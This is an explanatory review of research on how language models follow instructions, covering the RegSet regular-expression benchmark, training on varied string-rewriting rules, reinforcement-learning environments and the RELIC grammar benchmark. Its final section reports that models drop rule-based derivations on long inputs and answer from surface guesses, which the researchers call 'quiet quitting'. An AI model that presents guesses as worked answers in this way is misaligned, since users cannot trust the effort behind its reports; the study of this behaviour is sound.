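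When a string matches only if it has an even number of a's, on the other hand, changing any letter reverses the answer, so the answer cannot be known before the last letter. RegSet balances matching and non-matching strings where possible, which stops a model from scoring well by always answering False but does not make the non-matching strings any harder to recognise.

In the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they leave out of the published discussion of size. They draw an analogy with satisfiability problems, which ask whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Nearly all random formulas with few conditions per variable are satisfiable, and nearly all those with many are not, so a solver that only estimated the number of conditions would usually be right in both cases. The difficult problems lie in between,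 where about half the formulas are satisfiable. Two of the RegSet researchers, Richardson and Sabharwal, put problems of this kind into simple English for *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021), and found that they stopped being trivial for models in this balanced region. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that regular languages likewise become hard when about half of all strings match, because superficial patterns no longer reveal the answer. They put this point near 2¹³ strings, but half of the 32,767 strings is closer to 2¹⁴.

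If balance makes instructions harder, errors should peak when half the strings match and become rarer as a language approaches the set of all strings, whereas if imprecision does, errors should keep rising. The RegSet results can't show which explanation is right. The dividing line of 64 strings between small and large languages is only 0.2% of the total, so "large" covers nearly the whole range. The published graph also plots accuracy against a *minimum* size, so each point seems to average over every language above that size, which would hide any rise in accuracy among the largest languages. Balance alone can't make an instruction hard, since `(a|b)*a` is almost perfectly balanced and still trivial.

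Larger languages might also be harder because they tend to have other difficult properties. Finlayson and colleagues do not report controlling for these, but their published totals allow a partial check. About 20% of the six-operator expressions fell below the 90% standard. Even if all 73 large languages came from six-operator expressions, we would expect about 14 of them to fail at that rate, but 31 did.

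Periodicity doesn't account for the whole difference either. The researchers' filter for hard cases picked out 16 expressions whose languages were both large and periodic, so at least 16 of the 73 large languages were periodic (22%), compared with at most 41 of the 427 small ones (10%). But only 16 failures in the whole test were on periodic languages, so at least 15 of the 31 failures on large languages were on star-free ones. There were at most 57 large star-free languages, so the failure rate on them was at least 26%, compared with at most about 5% on small star-free languages. Evidently, neither periodicity nor the number of operators explains the difference between large and small languages on its own. The totals can't rule out that these factors explain it in combination with execution states. Testing that would require comparing expressions that differ only in size.

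Training is a more serious problem for the conjecture. The Exploration RegSet training set has mostly small languages, while the Hard RegSet training set has only large ones. If precise instructions were easier in themselves, the model trained on Hard RegSet should have done well on the small languages in the Exploration test. It met the 90% standard on only 55 of the 500 expressions in that test, and so on at most 13% of the 427 with small languages. The Hard set also lacks short strings and obvious mismatches, which probably explains part of this failure. But the failure is still hard to reconcile with a general rule that precision makes instructions easy.

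### Missing information and harder computation

An imprecise instruction in ordinary language can cause errors because it leaves out something the listener needs. Suppose an instruction fits k different intentions, all equally likely, and no output satisfies more than one of them. If qᵢ is the probability that the output satisfies intention i, then

P(success) = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) / k ≤ 1/k,

because the probabilities qᵢ cannot add up to more than 1. This limit applies to a person as much as to a model of any size. Asking one yes/no question at best doubles it. The executor can prepare one output for "yes" and another for "no", and together these satisfy at most two of the k intentions, so the chance of success is at most 2/k. After m such questions it is at most 2ᵐ/k, until it reaches 1.

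The request for a table at Luigi's gives neither the hour nor the number of people. With four plausible hours and four plausible party sizes, there are 16 possible intentions. If these are equally likely, an immediate booking succeeds at most one time in 16. One yes/no question raises this to one in eight, and four can identify the intention. A single open question, such as "What time, and for how many?", can also identify it because it has more than two possible answers. If some intentions are more likely than others, the best immediate guess succeeds as often as the most likely intention occurs, so a waiter who knows that a customer always comes at eight with his wife hardly needs to ask.

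An experiment with two possible tasks illustrates the difference between lacking information and failing to use it. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) asked people and models to label sentences such as "The bear is in the museum" as X or Y according to one of two features, in this case whether the subject is human or whether the place is indoors. The prompt included one labelled sentence for each letter, but either feature could explain both labels. One version of the instruction named the feature, and the other had "[category withheld]" in its place.

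When the instruction did not name the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%. That is the most one can expect to score when two intentions are equally likely and call for different labels, but choosing letters at random would give the same score. When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close, while most of the other models still did poorly. The instruction already gave all the information needed, so a clarifying question would not have helped those models.

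Negation was an exception among the withheld features. People scored 100% on it ("may not be in the film studio") without being told. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable, in which case the two intentions were not equally likely to them. They also found that training can improve a model's use of indirect evidence about an intention. They fine-tuned davinci, an older OpenAI model, on 272 prompts in which two features competed and a series of labelled sentences gradually showed which one counted. Afterwards it was much better at working out the intended feature in tasks it had not trained on. The same amount of fine-tuning on prompts without competing features did not improve it. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, but the limit of 1/k does not depend on the model.

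A broad instruction can cause errors even when nothing is missing from it, because the executor has more cases to distinguish. To follow "Flag every invoice dated 4 July 2026", a clerk only has to compare each date with the one given. "Flag every invoice dated on a weekend" is just as clear, but a clerk without a calendar has to work out the day of the week for each date. A broader instruction isn't always more work, though. "Flag every invoice dated after June" covers more days than the weekend rule, but the clerk only has to check the month.

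RegSet's errors can only be of this computational kind, because a perfect reader would get every string right. Suitable training examples also prevented many of them. If the instructions had lacked information, the model would have needed a different remedy, such as asking a question or making a better guess about what the speaker wants.

### Recognising and producing

In RegSet the model has to decide whether a given string is acceptable. Many everyday instructions instead ask the model to produce something acceptable, such as a poem, a program or a restaurant booking. Breadth can affect these two kinds of task in opposite ways.

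If a broader instruction allows every output that a narrower one allows, an executor who can carry out the narrower instruction can carry out the broader one by producing the same output. A judge who can assess outputs against the narrower instruction may not be able to do so for the broader one, because the judge must also tell the additional outputs it allows from those it still excludes.

Judging whether strings match an expression can be much harder than producing one that does. The model judged only 34% of test strings correctly for `b|(a|(a|b)b)*`, RegSet's lowest-scoring hard expression, but one can produce a match by taking the first option and writing b. All eight low-scoring expressions that Finlayson and colleagues list have a matching string of at most two letters that can be read directly from the expression. Large languages are also the easiest to match by luck. A string drawn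 at random from the 32,767 possible strings matches `(a|b)*a` half the time, and matches `(ab)*` about once in 4,000 draws.

Wagner and colleagues measure specificity as the logarithm of the ratio of possible outcomes to acceptable ones, which quantifies the same contrast. If the task is to write a matching string, `(ab)*` has a specificity of log₂(32,767/8), or about 12 bits, and `(a|b)*a` has about 1 bit. If the task is to say whether a given string matches, only one of the two possible answers is acceptable, so every expression has a specificity of 1 bit. By this measure, RegSet's instructions were all equally precise.

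A result about recognition is still relevant to models that grade essays, filter posts or check whether a contract complies with a policy. It is a poor basis for predicting that a general request, such as one for "a story about an animal", will be harder for a model to carry out than a specific one. If a model does struggle with such a request, the likelier reason is that the user had a particular kind of story in mind and did not say so, which makes the request underspecified. Producing an output can also involve recognition, as when a model drafts several versions and chooses one that complies. A broader request then makes more drafts acceptable but may make each one harder to check.

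### Training on general and ambiguous words

Regneri and colleagues compare generality and ambiguity directly, which is not possible with RegSet, but they test only word prediction. They invented 50 general words (such as "papango", for mango and papaya) and 50 ambiguous words for each of two collections, one of 1.9 million recipes and the other of 2.1 million children's stories.

They then produced 48 altered versions of the collections, each with 1 to 50 invented words of one kind. In half the versions, the invented word replaced both originals (such as "mango" and "papaya") everywhere. In the others, it replaced them half the time, so the originals stayed in use beside it, as synonyms do in real language. The researchers trained a model three times on each altered version and each of the two original collections, and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in held-out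 text.

Complete replacement raised overall accuracy for both kinds of invented word, and the rise was statistically significant once there were at least 20 invented words. Partial replacement did not change accuracy significantly. Regneri and colleagues attribute the gain to a more compact vocabulary, and could predict it almost perfectly from the ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens.

Part of this gain probably comes from the task being easier, since the model no longer has to choose between "mango" and "papaya". The invented words also made the texts longer, because the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, split these words into several pieces. Once a model has seen the first piece of "papango", the rest should be easy to predict, which would raise the average even if the model understood the recipe no better.

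Despite the overall gain, passages containing ambiguous words had significantly lower accuracy than passages containing neither invented words nor their originals. When the originals remained in use, passages containing them had even lower accuracy. Ambiguous words can apparently also make the ordinary words for the same things harder to predict.

General words did not measurably reduce accuracy. With complete replacement, accuracy was significantly higher in passages that contained them, and with partial replacement the difference was not significant. Regneri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of invented word, and the words they replace, are less reliable when the originals remain in use, but their comparison of passages supports this only for ambiguous words.

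The local results are fairly indirect evidence. The researchers measured accuracy over whole passages, not on the invented words themselves, and they compared passages about different things, some of which may have been harder to predict from the start. The models were also tiny by current standards. Even so, the general words are this experiment's closest counterpart to RegSet's large languages, and the harm came from the ambiguous words, which have no counterpart in RegSet.

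## Training experiments that vary the number and variety of instructions

RegSet's two training sets were the same size, so its scores don't show the effect of using more expressions or a more varied selection. Zhang, Wang and Charton varied both in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), using an even simpler instruction language. In two follow-up papers that year, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* and *Only-IF*, they extended the work and also tested the idea on more realistic tasks.

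### Rewriting strings

Each instruction is a rule x → y, which means "replace the first occurrence of x with y". The model receives x, y and a string, and has to write out the result. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* gives the example iss → art. Applied to mississippi, this rule produces martissippi, because only the leftmost iss changes. The word canada doesn't contain iss, so the correct output is canada.

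Rules like these make up a Markov algorithm, a kind of program that A. A. Markov described in 1954. The rules are in an ordered list, and the executor repeatedly applies the first one that fits, returning to the top of the list each time, until it reaches a stop rule or no rule fits. Such lists can express any computation, so a model that could apply any rule reliably could in theory run any program. In these experiments the model applied a single rule once, which takes very little reasoning, so if it fails on a new rule, it has probably not learned to read rules.

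Zhang and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers from scratch. In the main experiments, the strings had 50 letters and the patterns had 20. Each test had 100,000 examples, all with rules absent from training.

### How many rules a model needs

The researchers trained every model on a million examples but varied the number of rules those examples covered. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, although they saw more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Accuracy rose sharply at around 400 rules. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always generalised, even when each rule had only a handful of examples.

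Zhang and colleagues offer no theory of this threshold, but a plausible explanation is that a model trained on a few hundred rules can memorise each one separately, using x and y only to identify the rule. Memorising becomes harder as the number of rules grows, while the general procedure of finding x and writing y stays the same.

The researchers then added rules that did not apply, in 10% to 50% of the examples. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged. This is an easy habit to acquire. In an example from the follow-up papers, a set of 100,000 examples has 100 rules and 10% of the examples need no change. Copying is then correct 10,000 times, while each individual replacement is correct only 900 times. Models trained on more than about 400 rules handled both cases, and the share of inapplicable rules made little difference. (The papers put the threshold in the first experiment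 at 400 in one place and 500 in another, so these figures are approximate.)

The threshold also depends on the strings. In a further test, x occurred between 1 and 20 times in each test string, and the model still had to replace only the first occurrence. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Occurrences of x in the training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
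| 1 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 88 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 84 |
| 20 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 73 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0 | 62 | 94 | 94 |

Training on 500 rules with varied strings worked nearly as well as training on 2,000 rules whose strings all contained x once. Varied inputs can therefore partly make up for having fewer instructions, though they made no difference at 200 rules.

Real training sets rarely contain the same number of examples of every task, so Zhang and colleagues also tried uneven distributions, in which a few rules were very common and most were rare. This did little harm with 10,000 rules or more, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the distribution became too uneven. They suggest that a rule with less than 0.1% of the examples contributes very little to training, so the model has in effect trained on fewer than 500 rules. This explanation can't be quite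 right, because each rule in an even set of 100,000 has only 0.001% of the examples, and models trained on sets that large still generalised. The drop in accuracy may instead come from the common rules, since a model that memorises those can get most of its training examples right.

### Many rules of the same kind

A thousand rules can still be very much alike. To find out whether that matters, Zhang and colleagues built rules from three restricted classes of pattern, each with a setting k:

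| Class | How the pattern is formed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Each letter occurs k times in a row | aaabbbccc (k = 3) |
| Periodic | A block of letters occurs k times | abcabc (k = 2) |
| Mirrored | A block alternates with its reverse, making k blocks | abccbaabc (k = 3) |

A higher k makes a class narrower. The patterns in this experiment had 60 letters, so at k = 6 the choice of ten letters fixes the whole pattern. That still allows 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) different patterns, which is more than enough rules for the experiment, but all the rules in a class had the same form.

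Models trained on one class of rules with a high k could apply new rules with the same k, but they scored zero on rules with a lower k and on unrestricted rules. They had probably learned a procedure that relied on the rules' regularity, such as writing every letter three times. Models trained on a mixture of repeated and periodic rules failed in the same way.

Models trained on a mixture of all three classes, with k between 3 and 6, did generalise to lower k and to unrestricted rules, but they needed more rules than before. Models trained on 500 rules still failed, while those trained on 5,000 reached high accuracy. Narrower classes made generalisation harder at any given number of rules.

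This is the best evidence in the three papers that the variety of instructions matters separately from their number. It doesn't establish how much variety is enough. Zhang and colleagues report only one of the three possible pairs of classes, so the success may depend on combining mirrored rules with one of the other classes rather than on having three classes.

### From strings to code and general assistants

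Most pretrained models can already replace strings, so for Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers added a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. If the instruction is to replace "dog" with "cat" using a shift of one, "The dog slept" becomes "The dbu slept". They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 sentences, 40% of which did not contain the word to replace. When the training set had few different instructions, the model handled only these unchanged sentences correctly. With more instructions, it also learned to replace and encrypt. At 9,000 instructions, removing half the examples hurt performance only when they were removed unevenly.

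*Only-IF* also tests models on algebra, where a rule no longer matches the expression letter for letter. To apply a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², the model has to recognise that 2x + 5 corresponds to a. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 50,000 examples, and it again did better on unseen rules when those examples covered more rules.

The results for code are less clear-cut. The researchers tested whether a model would write better code if they replaced some of its coding examples with unrelated instructions. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 20,000 examples and averaged its scores on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and on extended versions of both. The model scored 64.2% with coding examples alone. Replacing 2,000 of them with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset raised this to 67.2%, but replacing 5,000 gave only 64.5%. A second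 model, CodeQwen-7B, rose from 65.4% to 68.1% with 2,000 Alpaca examples, and to 68.5% with 1,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 reasoning problems.

These gains are small and uneven. DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval rose from 62.2% to 68.3%, which is ten more of its 164 problems, but its score on MBPP fell from 75.7% to 75.4%. For one mixture, the two models have identical scores on every benchmark in the first follow-up, probably because of a copying error. With 75,000 examples, the best mixture scored 68.4%, coding examples alone scored 66.4%, and a mixture with 15,000 outside examples scored 65.9%. *Only-IF* points out that the best varied set of 20,000 examples scored higher than the 75,000 coding examples. But according to the first follow-up, the larger runs trained all of the model's parameters and the others trained far fewer, so the results aren't directly comparable.

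The last experiment in *Only-IF* concerns general assistants. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a set of problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and replaced part of it with Alpaca or with OpenOrca, another broad instruction dataset. They measured instruction following with IFEval, the benchmark of verifiable constraints, and compared other abilities using tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning:

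| Training examples | Instruction following | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 Alpaca | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 60,000 UltraInteract | 22.0 | 50.4 |
| 50,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 40.1 | 51.9 |
| 40,000 UltraInteract, 20,000 OpenOrca | 46.7 | 49.8 |
| 40,000 UltraInteract, 20,000 Alpaca | 31.9 | 47.9 |

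Instruction following improved greatly, while the other scores rose by a few points or fell. The paper's claim that variety matters more than quantity depends heavily on the instruction-following scores in the first column. Training on 20,000 examples that include OpenOrca gave an average of 44.9 across all benchmarks, compared with 41.7 for 80,000 examples from UltraInteract alone. Without the instruction-following scores, the averages are 49.0 and 51.6, so the larger set does better. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement comes from variety itself, because UltraInteract contains little everyday instruction following, and adding either of the other datasets supplies practice in the skill that IFEval measures.

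### Learning functions from examples

The effect of variety is easier to isolate when the similarity between tasks can be measured exactly. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses linear functions for this reason. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. The prompts contain no instructions, so the study concerns new tasks rather than new descriptions of tasks.

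Each task is a list of ten weights, w. The prompt contains pairs of an input x, which is a list of ten numbers, and an output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀. After up to 50 pairs, the model must predict the output for a new input. The weight vector has length one, so each task is a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. Training tasks came from a cap of points within an angle φ of one pole, and test tasks could come from anywhere on the sphere.

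Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. Adding noise to the outputs moved this transition to about 135°, but using fewer layers or fewer dimensions did not move it.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so these models were extrapolating to the remaining 6% or so. In three dimensions, the same cap covers only 75%, yet the transition came at the same angle, so the proportion covered can't determine where the transition occurs.

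Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models with different combinations of cap width and number of tasks (4 to 2,048). Models trained on few tasks fitted those tasks but could not do new ones. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could do new tasks from that cap only, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap could do new tasks from the whole sphere. Training on the restricted string-rewriting rules gave the second of these results, with models succeeding on new rules of the same form and failing on others.

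Models trained on narrow caps did benefit from specialising. Given only a few examples, they predicted tasks inside the cap better than ordinary least squares, the standard general method for fitting a linear function. Varied training may also not prepare a model for every kind of change. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed when the test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks, or when the kind of function changed.

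### Number of tasks or examples per task

When the total number of training examples is fixed, adding tasks reduces the number of examples per task. A string-rewriting model trained on 200 rules has 5,000 examples of each rule, while one trained on 1,000 rules has 1,000 of each. Zhang and colleagues write that models trained on too few rules fail no matter how many examples each rule has, but their main experiment tests only one number of examples per rule for each number of rules.

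Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, separated the effect of the number of tasks from that of the number of examples per task. They trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of biased dice, where the task is to work out the bias. Three common tasks supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the rest. With few rare tasks, the models behaved as if they were choosing among the biases seen in training, but with many, they estimated the bias directly from the rolls, which also works for a new die. When the researchers kept the number of examples per rare task constant while adding tasks, the models did not make this switch within the range tested. They conclude that the shortage of examples per task had caused it.

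If the same holds for string rewriting, a model with 200 rules fails partly because it has so many examples of each that memorising works well. A fixed budget is still better used on new instructions than on more examples of old ones, but 400 would not be a general minimum. Whether a model generalises also depends on how long it is trained. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies two thresholds of variety. Above the lower one, a model generalises at some point during training, but it continues to do so only above the higher one, so between the two it can learn a general method and later lose it.

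### Variety in reinforcement learning

Larger models have been tested with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The counterpart of a rule is an environment, a program that generates problems of one kind, such as sorting or Sudoku, and checks the answers. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, held back 50 for testing and trained models on up to 256 of the others. Training on more environments consistently improved results on the 50 unseen ones. Training on all 400 also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 from continuing its original training. However, the new training also adjusted the difficulty of problems as the model improved, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

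Comparisons with a fixed training budget have produced mixed results. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports significant gains outside the training domain from dividing the same number of problems among several environments. In *Forge* (2026), the score on unfamiliar tasks was 53.6 after training on ten tasks and 53.0 after training on three, though the paper calls its finding striking. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), a model learned to operate a computer from 3,000 recordings of a stronger model, and drawing those recordings from 80 environments instead of 10 brought a modest gain.

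More variety can also lower performance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that this sometimes happened when they trained agents that work from images on more types of environment with the same amount of computation. Training a single model on the whole mixture, instead of one model per environment, lowered the average score from 48.4 to 43.2. When they converted the same images to text, the score fell only from 70.4 to 69.5, so the conflict between environments did not come from the logic of the tasks alone. A selection of 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities with little overlap or conflict, could outperform the full pool of 200.

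*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) also supports careful selection, for robots that follow instructions made up of several subtasks. Success on new combinations of subtasks generally rose with the number of subtask pairs in training. When demonstrations were scarce, a small set of combinations chosen for its structure, with more demonstrations of each, worked better than a few demonstrations of every combination.

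### What this suggests about RegSet

None of these experiments used regular expressions, so applying them to RegSet requires interpretation. The most natural reading is that RegSet's Hard training set was too narrow. A thousand rules were enough for string rewriting, but the thousand Hard expressions were all of one kind. The model trained on them failed on most of the broader Exploration set, much as models trained on repeated patterns failed on ordinary ones. The lack of short training strings could also have hurt its performance considerably, since string-rewriting models did much worse when every training string contained x the same number of times.

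Lack of variety explains less of the failure to generalise in the other direction, from the Exploration set to the Hard set, because the Hard expressions remained difficult even for the model trained on them. String-replacement rules are all about equally easy to apply, whereas some regular expressions require modular counting. More varied training might stop a model from relying on shortcuts without enabling it to do this counting.

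Training on a mixture of the two RegSet collections would not show whether variety improves generalisation, because the model would have practised on both kinds of test. A better experiment, based on the three-class one, would train a model on several narrow families of expressions and test it on a family that resembles none of them, keeping the number of examples per expression constant. If accuracy rose with the number of families, variety would be the likely cause.

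## Language models tested on grammars given in the prompt

The models in RegSet and the string-rewriting experiments were trained on the same kind of instruction they were tested on. Most people who use language models instead write an instruction into a prompt and expect a general-purpose model to carry it out. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted RegSet's idea to this situation in *RELIC*. The model receives a complete grammar and a string, and must answer Yes if the grammar generates the string and No if it doesn't. The grammars are context-free, which makes them more expressive than regular expressions and closer to the nested structure of programming languages and English.

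### How a context-free grammar works

A context-free grammar is a list of rules for building strings. Its symbols are of two kinds: terminals, which appear in the finished string, and nonterminals, which are placeholders that the rules replace. Every string starts out as the nonterminal S. A rule applies wherever its placeholder occurs, whatever the neighbouring symbols are, which is why these grammars are called context-free. This one has four rules, with terminals in lower case:

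1. S → P Q
2. Q → S S
3. P → a
4. S → b

To derive the string ababb, we replace the leftmost placeholder at each step:

S ⇒ PQ ⇒ aQ ⇒ aSS ⇒ abS ⇒ abPQ ⇒ abaQ ⇒ abaSS ⇒ ababS ⇒ ababb

If a means "add the next two items" and b stands for a number, the strings of this grammar are sums, and ababb is a sum whose second item is another sum. No regular expression can specify this language, because recognising its strings requires tracking how many b's are still to come. Each a adds one to that number, which has no upper limit, so a finite automaton, with its fixed number of states, cannot track it for every string.

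Each rule above rewrites a nonterminal as either two nonterminals (a nonlexical rule) or one terminal (a lexical rule). This is Chomsky normal form, which all of RELIC's grammars use.

### The benchmark

Petty and colleagues generated about 1,000 grammars by drawing rules at random and deleting those that could never contribute to a finished string. They kept 200, chosen to make the numbers of terminals, nonterminals, lexical rules and nonlexical rules as weakly correlated as possible. Each grammar has fewer than 500 of each.

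For each grammar, the researchers aimed to produce ten matching and ten non-matching strings of every length from 1 to 50. The non-matching strings are random sequences of the grammar's terminals, so many are probably far from anything the grammar generates. The researchers' software can also make harder non-matching strings by slightly altering matching ones, but they didn't use these because the models already did badly on the easier kind.

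There are so many possible grammars that a model has almost certainly never seen the one in its prompt, though it may well have read about context-free grammars and how to check strings against them. In the terms used for RegSet, the instruction is new, but the instruction language is probably familiar from pretraining. The prompt includes no labelled strings. The model can use any reasoning strategy, provided that its response ends in Yes or No.

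### Why longer grammars and strings take more work

The standard method for checking a string starts with short stretches and works up to longer ones. It first lists the nonterminals that can produce each single letter. For each longer stretch, it tries every way of splitting it in two and looks for a rule that joins a nonterminal for the left piece to one for the right piece. In ababb, the final bb can come from Q by rule 2. That makes abb an S by rule 1, babb a Q by rule 2, and the whole string an S by rule 1, so the answer is Yes.

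A string of length ℓ has (ℓ³ − ℓ)/6 combinations of a stretch and a cut. If a grammar has G nonlexical rules and we try each of them at every cut, the number of checks is

G × (ℓ³ − ℓ)/6.

For ababb and its two nonlexical rules, this comes to 40 checks, four of which succeed. For a string of 50 symbols and 500 rules, it comes to about 10.4 million. A well-written program can skip many of these checks, but doubling the number of rules still doubles the work, and doubling the string's length multiplies it by about eight. A finite automaton makes one move per letter, so doubling the string's length only doubles its work.

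A transformer that answers immediately has to apply the grammar in a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of moderate size can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the input. They conclude that a transformer cannot check strings against arbitrary context-free grammars, provided TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, as most theorists believe.

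That conclusion doesn't quite apply to RELIC, because it concerns grammars with rules that replace a nonterminal with nothing, and RELIC has no such rules. A weaker argument does apply. Grammars in RELIC's format can specify any regular language, leaving aside the empty string, and simulating finite automata is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as is also generally believed, a transformer that answers immediately cannot recognise some of these languages. (Parity is not one of them, since TC⁰ circuits can count.) These limits hold only for sufficiently long inputs, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, so they cannot be used to predict whether a particular model will fail on 50 symbols. The same paper also shows that a transformer can execute an instruction perfectly if the instruction is written out as a TC⁰ circuit.

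### How long the chain of thought has to be

A chain of thought removes the fixed limit on stages, because the model can read back what it has written and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of intermediate tokens to the problems that an idealised transformer can solve:

| Intermediate tokens | What they make possible | Upper limit |
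|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | TC⁰ |
| Proportional to the logarithm of the input length | No known example of a new ability | Problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to the input length | All regular languages | Context-sensitive languages, a class beyond the context-free ones |
| A polynomial in the input length | Checking strings against any context-free grammar | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

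RELIC misstates this theory by placing transformers with a linear chain of thought "in" NC¹. The theorem shows that they can solve at least the hardest problems in NC¹, and their upper limit is considerably higher.

Petty and colleagues estimate that the chain of thought needs at least about G·ℓ^1.7 steps and at most about G·ℓ⁶, but the theorem supports only a smaller minimum. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, an ordinary computer can reproduce t steps of chain of thought in roughly t² time, so a problem that takes time T needs at least about √T steps. The fastest known algorithms for a fixed context-free grammar take about ℓ^2.4 time, which gives a minimum of about ℓ^1.2 steps. Nobody has proved that faster algorithms are impossible, so even the claim that the chain must grow faster than the string is a reasonable assumption rather than a proven result. A model that writes out the standard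 method will certainly need far more tokens for long strings than for short ones.

A transformer could also get more computation without writing anything, by repeating some of its layers and adding blank symbols to the input as working space. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is enough to recognise every context-free language, but the number of blanks its method needs grows with the sixth power of the string's length, reaching the order of 15.6 billion for 50 symbols. If the grammar allows at most one derivation tree for each string, the requirement falls to the third power, or about 125,000 blanks. These figures assume that the grammar is built into the network rather than read from a prompt. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes that repeating layers and adding blanks together remain less powerful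 than a chain of thought.

Jerad and colleagues found that one method of recognising strings needs fewer resources when the grammar allows only one derivation per string. At least for that method, this gives some theoretical support to the idea that an instruction is harder to follow when there are several routes to track, although RegSet's own results did not support that idea.

### What the models scored

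Petty and colleagues tested eight models, and ran the five from OpenAI between 14 April and 1 May 2025. They weighted matching and non-matching strings equally, so guessing scores 50%:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 | 1.9 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 63.4 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 54.1 | 3.0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 53.9 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 | 2.3 |
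| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 | 3.3 |

Only the first three are clearly above chance. The DeepSeek model's score may understate its ability, because it is a reasoning model and the researchers limited its responses to 2,048 tokens. Several models also leaned strongly towards one answer. At 50 symbols, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4.1-mini answered Yes to nearly everything, while gpt-4.1 mostly answered No at every length.

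The averages combine good results on small problems with near-random results on large ones. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, so they had understood the task. As the number of nonlexical rules approached 500, every model fell to chance or below. Accuracy also dropped as strings got longer, with the turning point between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

The number of nonlexical rules mattered most. For o3, its logarithm had a correlation of −0.75 with the F1 score, a measure that penalises a bias towards one answer. For lexical rules the correlation was −0.22. This would be expected if the difficulty lies in searching for a derivation, because an executor looks up lexical rules once for each symbol in the string but may have to try the nonlexical rules at every cut.

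Even among grammars of similar size, most of the models tended to have difficulty with the same ones, and RELIC doesn't identify what these have in common. The paper shows that long instructions are hard to execute, but it doesn't compare grammars by how many strings they generate, which is the property behind RegSet's conjecture about imprecise instructions. It therefore leaves open whether broad instructions are also hard to execute.

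### From derivations to guesses

Some responses contain a sound derivation. In one, gpt-4.1-mini listed the ways to split a five-symbol string, found the rules it needed among many irrelevant ones and reached the correct answer. Other responses start with a valid method but go wrong partway. The DeepSeek model was correct to reject one string, but its reason was that the string didn't contain the symbol t27, which was not in the grammar.

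Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify responses from the three gpt-4.1 models as rule-based or heuristic. Rule-based responses gave a full derivation or rigorously ruled one out, while heuristic responses argued from surface features, such as the length of the string. On 62 responses that people had also classified, GPT-5 agreed with the majority 83% of the time. The share of rule-based responses peaked for very short strings and fell quickly as length increased.

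The number of reasoning tokens followed a similar course. It rose at first as strings grew longer, peaked at around 10% of the models' limits and then declined, although the correct method would have required a steep increase. OpenAI does not show the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts also rose and fell, so the researchers infer that these models started guessing too. They call the pattern "quiet quitting".

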